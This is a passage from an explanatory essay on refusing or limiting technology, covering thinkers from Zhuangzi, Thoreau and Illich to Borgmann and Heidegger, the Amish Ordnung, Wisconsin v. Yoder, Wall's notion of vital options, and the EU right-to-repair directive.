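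Anyone making this argument would therefore have to show that a collapse is very likely, that nothing else could prevent it or make it less deadly, and that hastening it would do more than postpone the next one. Kaczynski doesn't come close to showing any of this. Moen notes that Kaczynski expects either the end of humanity or a society of tame and contented people, but gives no good reason to think these are the only possibilities. Kaczynski also thinks that no society can accurately predict its own future for long, so it is hard to see how he could know this.

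The danger that technology might wipe out humanity is a stronger reason for alarm, since extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. Even a much smaller chance of extinction could justify great sacrifices. But the risk comes from particular technologies, such as engineered diseases, and not from tractors or sewage works, so it is a reason to control those technologies. Societies can prepare for the failure of the systems people rely on by keeping stores of grain and seed, hand pumps, and water plants that can run without the grid. These would save lives in a collapse and cost very little if it never came.

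## Refusing some technologies and keeping others

Kaczynski thought people had to accept modern technology whole or give it all up, because its good parts depend on its bad ones. Most people who refuse technology refuse only some of it, so they don't have to explain how billions of people would be fed without fertiliser. But they need some way of deciding which technologies to refuse.

### A jar and an axe

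The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese book mostly from the fourth and third centuries BC, contains one of the oldest recorded refusals of a technology. In James Legge's translation, published by the Chinese Text Project as *Heaven and Earth*, a disciple of Confucius named Zigong meets an old man who waters his vegetables with a jar that he carries from the well in his arms. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a weighted lever that would water a hundred plots a day with very little effort. The gardener answers that he knows about it but would be ashamed to use it, because his teacher taught him that ingenious devices lead to "a scheming mind", which spoils a person's simplicity. A more literal translation of that phrase is "machine heart", which gives *The Notion of the Machine Heart*, a thesis on the story, its title.

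The gardener objects to what the well-sweep would do to him, not to losing his self-sufficiency. A well-sweep is a pole with a weight on one end, and he could build and mend one himself. Zigong praises the sweep for getting large results from little strength, and the gardener doesn't want to start thinking about his garden in that way. But his jar and the channels he has dug are devices too, and he doesn't explain why the sweep would corrupt him when they haven't.

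Confucius is less impressed by the gardener than Zigong is. He says the gardener "knows the first thing, but not the sequel to it", because he looks after what is inside him and neglects what is outside. Someone who had really returned to simplicity, Confucius says, could enjoy himself in the common ways of the world. On this view, the gardener refuses the sweep because his simplicity would not survive using it.

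Emerson's friend Henry David Thoreau had a more practical test. In July 1845 he moved into a cabin he had built beside Walden Pond in Massachusetts, and he lived there for just over two years. He was trying to find out how little he needed to buy, so in *Walden* (1854) he recorded the help he had, often with the prices. Emerson owned the land. Thoreau borrowed an axe, bought the boards of a railway worker's shanty, hired a man and a team for the ploughing, and walked into the village every day or two. People who read *Walden* as a book about self-sufficiency often point out how much help this was.

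Thoreau measured the cost of a thing by how much of his life he had to give for it. The train to Fitchburg, thirty miles away, cost ninety cents, nearly a day's wages. He reckoned that he could walk there before night, while a friend who first had to earn the fare would probably arrive the next day. He found that about six weeks' work a year would pay for everything he needed, which left the rest for reading, writing and walking. So he valued needing little as a means, much as Socrates did, and his end was a life on his own terms. He said he didn't want anyone else to adopt his way of living.

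The result of Thoreau's test depends on wages and fares, which change over time. Most workers in Massachusetts can now earn a thirty-mile train fare in about an hour or less, so by his reasoning he should take the train today.

### Three more tests

Thoreau counted what a machine costs the person who uses it. Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born social critic and former priest, also asked what it costs everybody else. Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, calls tools "convivial" to the extent that they meet conditions like these:

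- Anybody can use them easily, as often or as seldom as they like.
- People use them for purposes they have chosen themselves.
- One person's use doesn't stop another person from using them equally.
- Nobody has to use them just because they exist.

A bicycle and a hand pump do well on all four. Illich thought the telephone did too, because anyone with a coin could call whomever they liked and say what they wanted.

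Cars do badly, especially on the last condition. Illich says they have a "radical monopoly", meaning that one type of product dominates, whatever the brand. Once cars have spread a town out, as in Kaczynski's argument, breaking up a firm that made every car would not help people who walk. According to Ill Will, an online journal, the key issue for Illich is whether people can still find an alternative or "decently do without" the product. In a later essay, Illich applied Thoreau's sum to the car. He calculated that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money for it, and covered 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour.

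Illich extended the complaint to every fast vehicle, including buses. That seems too strong, because a good bus service often lets people live without a car. But he didn't want to abolish everything that failed his test. In *Tools for Conviviality*, he called for a balance between tools that create the demands they satisfy and tools that help people do things for themselves.

In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), the philosopher Albert Borgmann contrasts a wood stove or hearth with central heating. The hearth provided warmth, but it also gave the family a place to gather and gave each member a job: someone cut the wood, the children kept the woodbox filled, and someone got up early to light the fire. Central heating provides only warmth, at the turn of a dial, and its machinery is out of sight in the basement. Borgmann calls things of this second sort "devices". He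 wanted people to keep a few demanding activities at the centre of their lives, such as cooking and eating together or playing music, and to use devices, including boilers, for the rest.

Borgmann's hearth is a weak example of a technology worth keeping, because smoke from household fires still kills about three million people a year. The person who lit the fire early in the morning, usually the mother, may also not have felt that it brought the family together. His argument still holds if we value the gathering more than the fire. Like Crawford's case for mending motorcycles, it supports keeping only a few demanding tasks.

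The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought the problem lay in people's attitudes. In his *Memorial Address*, a 1955 speech, he says it would be foolish to attack technology blindly, because everyone depends on it. He worried less about the hydrogen bomb than about people coming to accept calculation as the only way of thinking, so that nature, for example, looked like nothing but "a gigantic gasoline station". He advises saying both yes and no to devices, using them while remaining able to "let go of them any time". This attitude, which he calls "releasement", resembles the simplicity that Confucius thought the gardener lacked. Sanderson, in *Martin Heidegger on Technology*, explains that moving off the grid would miss the point, since someone who forces the land to free her from machines still treats the world as a supply of things to use. Being free here means being as able to ignore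 a phone's notifications as to check them.

### Testing a smartphone

A smartphone meets most of Illich's conditions. A child can work one, owners can use it for their own purposes, such as learning Greek, and one person's call doesn't stop another's. But owning one is becoming compulsory, because some car parks, banks and concert halls assume that every customer carries a phone.

The smartphone fits Borgmann's idea of a device very closely, because it supplies maps, music, photographs and company without its owner knowing how. It can easily displace a family's conversation at dinner. But a grandmother who teaches a child in another country to make dumplings over a video call is using the phone for the kind of activity Borgmann admired, so his test applies more to how a household uses the phone than to the phone itself.

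Heidegger's advice would give different answers for two people with the same model of phone if one leaves it in a drawer all weekend and the other wakes at three to look at it. Weak will alone doesn't explain the second person's habit, because companies work hard to hold users' attention. But a woman who can't get into her bank account without a phone isn't free to give it up whenever she likes, however calm she feels about it. Heidegger's freedom therefore depends on something like Illich's last condition, which no individual can bring about by changing her attitude.

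This suggests that most people have little reason to refuse smartphones but good reason to oppose rules and services that make them compulsory. Opposition would take cooperation, which Heidegger doubted could work. He said that no group of people could "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age", but at least one group has directed its own small part of that history.

### How an Amish district decides

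The Amish are Christians whose ancestors came to North America from Switzerland and southern Germany. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their population at 421,200 in June 2026, counting all the groups that travel by horse and buggy. They live in 3,285 church districts, each with about 20 to 40 households. The Old Order Amish are the largest branch.

Each district has its own rules, the *Ordnung*, which are mostly unwritten. A question usually arises when a few members start using something new. The district's ordained men, whom members nominate and then choose by lot, discuss it, often with leaders of nearby districts. They put a recommendation to all baptised members, including women, who can't be ordained. Twice a year, before communion, members say whether they are at peace with the rules and with one another, and serious disagreement can delay communion.

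Around 1920, Amish leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided against connecting homes to the power lines. The sociologist Donald Kraybill explains in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989) that they objected to a permanent link to the outside world and the things it might bring into the house, which later included television, rather than to electricity itself. Many Amish families therefore use batteries, gas refrigerators, and diesel engines that drive workshop tools with compressed air. Members may hire a driver but not own a car, because car owners could work, shop and visit anywhere, while travelling by horse keeps neighbours close. Many districts put the telephone in a shed at the end of the lane, so a farmer can ring the vet without calls interrupting dinner.

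These distinctions make sense as ways of keeping people in need of their neighbours, though outsiders often find them arbitrary. The distinctions have little to do with self-sufficiency, since the Amish buy diesel, sell milk and furniture, and go to hospital in hired vans. A farmer whose barn burns down relies on his neighbours to rebuild it, and the Amish think he should.

In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall claims that the Amish community isn't autonomous but doesn't argue for it. The obvious evidence that the community offers too few options is that children leave school at about 14, most adults work on farms, in small workshops or at home, and the community decides what members may wear and drive. Defenders can answer that Amish people control their technology far more than other Americans do. A baptised member has one voice among perhaps fifty or eighty in deciding where the telephone goes,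 while hardly any other Americans took part in a collective decision about whether to have smartphones.

This defence is partly right, but a group's control over its tools isn't the same as each member's control over her life. Hobbes drew a similar distinction between the liberty of the city of Lucca and the liberty of its citizens. A vote on hay balers doesn't help a young woman who wants to become a surgeon. The group also has great power over its members, because those who leave after baptism face shunning, and even their parents may refuse to eat at the same table with them.

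Amish baptism is a promise that a person makes as a young adult, usually between about 18 and 22. Wall accepts that people can bind themselves by marrying and still govern their own lives, unless the marriage leaves them too few options, as in Mill's example of polygamy. Baptism seems to fall between an equal marriage and a polygamous one. Those who join know the rules, and those who leave before baptism aren't shunned. But young Amish people have had little chance to prepare for any other life.

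Elizabethtown College reports that 85 per cent or more of Amish children join the church. The demographer Cory Anderson, in an interview published by Penn State, gives about the same figure and says that even fewer seem to have left recently. Defenders take this as a sign that people like the life, but it could also mean that leaving is hard. Charles Hurst and David McConnell found in *An Amish Paradox* (2010) that in one large Ohio settlement the strictest groups kept the most young people, which fits both explanations. Anderson also found only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years, so very few people with other options have chosen Amish life, though converts have a great deal to learn. Leaving is possible, since about one child in seven doesn't join.

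Wall seems right that the Amish have a narrow range of options, but some may still govern their own lives. A thirty-year-old woman who has worked among outsiders, knows people who left, and wants to stay has made a choice that matters, even if she had fewer alternatives than Rosa had when Rosa chose nursing.

### The children's own wishes

The hardest question concerns children, who haven't promised anything. In the late 1960s Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, took their children out after the eighth grade, and a court fined them five dollars each. They argued that high school would expose their children to worldly values at the age when they should be learning Amish work and faith, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the US Supreme Court ruled for them.

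Wisconsin argued in the case that education prepares people to be self-reliant and self-sufficient members of society. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed in his majority opinion, but said that another year or two of school would add little for children who were already learning farming and housekeeping from their parents. He noted that the Amish supported themselves and refused public welfare. His reasoning assumes that the children would stay in the community. A girl who left at 20 would be used to hard work but might lack the schooling to train as a nurse.

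Justice William Douglas partly dissented. Only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school, so he agreed with the result only for her father. He thought the courts should hear what the other children wanted, because the case put at risk "the future of the student, not the future of the parents". The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that nobody had shown that any child disagreed.

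Douglas seems right that the children's wishes mattered, but asking them would not have settled much. A 14-year-old girl whose whole family is Amish and who has never been inside a high school will probably say what her parents hope to hear. Joel Feinberg discussed the case in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) and argued that adults should keep a child's important options open until she can choose for herself. No upbringing can keep them all open; a child raised in a city flat, for example, will probably never become a farmer. But two more years of school would have opened many more options for the Amish children than it closed, unless high school led so many of them to leave that the community couldn't survive, as the fathers feared.

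### Refusing alone

An Amish family without a car has a school, a church and most of its friends within reach of a buggy, because its neighbours have refused cars too. A woman in an ordinary suburb can give up her own car but can't make her neighbours do the same, and she may have none of these within reach. Nobody forbids her to walk, so she has freedom from interference. But if walking rules out nearly every job in the area, she can refuse the car only by giving up much else that she wants.

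Thoreau was luckier, because Concord was a short walk away and he could go back whenever he liked. Wall considers someone who wants to copy Thoreau and live alone for a long time in undisturbed nature. He notes that this plan is unlikely to appear on the lists some philosophers have made of the basic choices everyone needs, such as those about work, politics and close relationships. This doesn't trouble him greatly, since nearly everyone forms plans from what their society offers. He worries more about people who did so and then saw the option disappear.

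Wall gives the example of a man who has organised his life around a family farm. If bigger and more mechanised farms drive him out of business, he may still have many other jobs open to him, but none would let him continue the life he chose. Wall calls the options a person must have to live the life she has chosen "vital options". They differ from person to person, so no general list can include them. Raz similarly says that the longer people have been committed to a project, the less able they are to drop it and take up another.

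It doesn't follow that the farmer has a right to his farm. Wall separates an *interest* in an option from a *claim* to it. The farmer's interest becomes a claim only if it is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on others, such as paying more for food. A society may reasonably refuse to impose those duties, but Wall says it should then admit that it is putting its economic interests above some members' autonomy, and not take comfort in the thought that they still have the same basic options as everyone else. He doubts that any set of options could be adequate for everybody in a modern society, because protecting old ways of life can get in the way of new ones.

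Wall doesn't propose a method for weighing these interests, but the cost of protecting an option must matter a great deal. Keeping every family farm going would cost other people money every year, and poor families would feel it most, whereas keeping a coin slot in the parking machine costs a council very little. So a retired man who has always used cash and letters may have a stronger claim to protection than the farmer, although he has much less at stake. The farmer may at least have a claim to enough time and help to finish his working life or learn other work.

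In June 2023, 94 per cent of those who voted in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes the right to a life offline. The constitutional right mainly binds public authorities, so the operator of a private car park could still require customers to use an app.

### Keeping the machine on better terms

People can also accept a machine but change the terms on which they depend on it. Crawford complained about cars without a dipstick. Many newer products, including some phones, are worse because their makers can use software to reject parts they didn't supply. Owners therefore still depend on the maker after paying for the product.

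A European Union directive on repair, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, limits this power. The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) requires manufacturers of certain goods to repair them on request, within a reasonable time and for a reasonable price, unless repair is impossible. They can't refuse just because someone else has already tried to repair the product. They must sell spare parts at prices that don't discourage repair. They may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repair, or stop independent repairers from using second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet the law's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*, customers who choose repair over replacement under the legal guarantee get that guarantee extended by a year.

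Only a minority of owners will ever open up a washing machine, so the directive does more for freedom from domination than for self-reliance. An owner who sends a phone back to its maker still depends on the maker, but the maker can no longer refuse the repair or charge whatever it likes. Using a local repair shop reduces that dependence. Owners who want to do their own repairs also benefit, because they can try without losing the right to a professional repair if they fail.

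The directive's exceptions are wide. Manufacturers may still obstruct repair for "legitimate and objective factors", such as protecting intellectual property, and the campaign group Right to Repair Europe (2026) notes that the directive doesn't define a reasonable price. The duty to repair covers goods such as washing machines, refrigerators, phones and tablets. It doesn't cover powered wheelchairs, so it does nothing for Ruth, whose life depends on one far more than most people's depend on a dishwasher. The directive also excludes water, gas and electricity from its definition of goods. A phone with a new battery still needs a network and software updates.

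Enforcement has started slowly. Germany's law took effect on 23 July 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Manufacturers face extra repair requirements as new legislation takes effect*, 2026), but on 25 September the Commission opened proceedings against 18 countries that hadn't reported putting the directive fully into national law (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). Since June 2025, separate rules have required smartphone makers to publish repair information. Opsomer (2026), in *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules, 80% of Smartphones Still Lack Required Repair Information*, reports that this information is still missing for four phones in five. Opsomer works for iFixit, which sells repair parts and tools and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, as do owners who want to replace a cracked screen.
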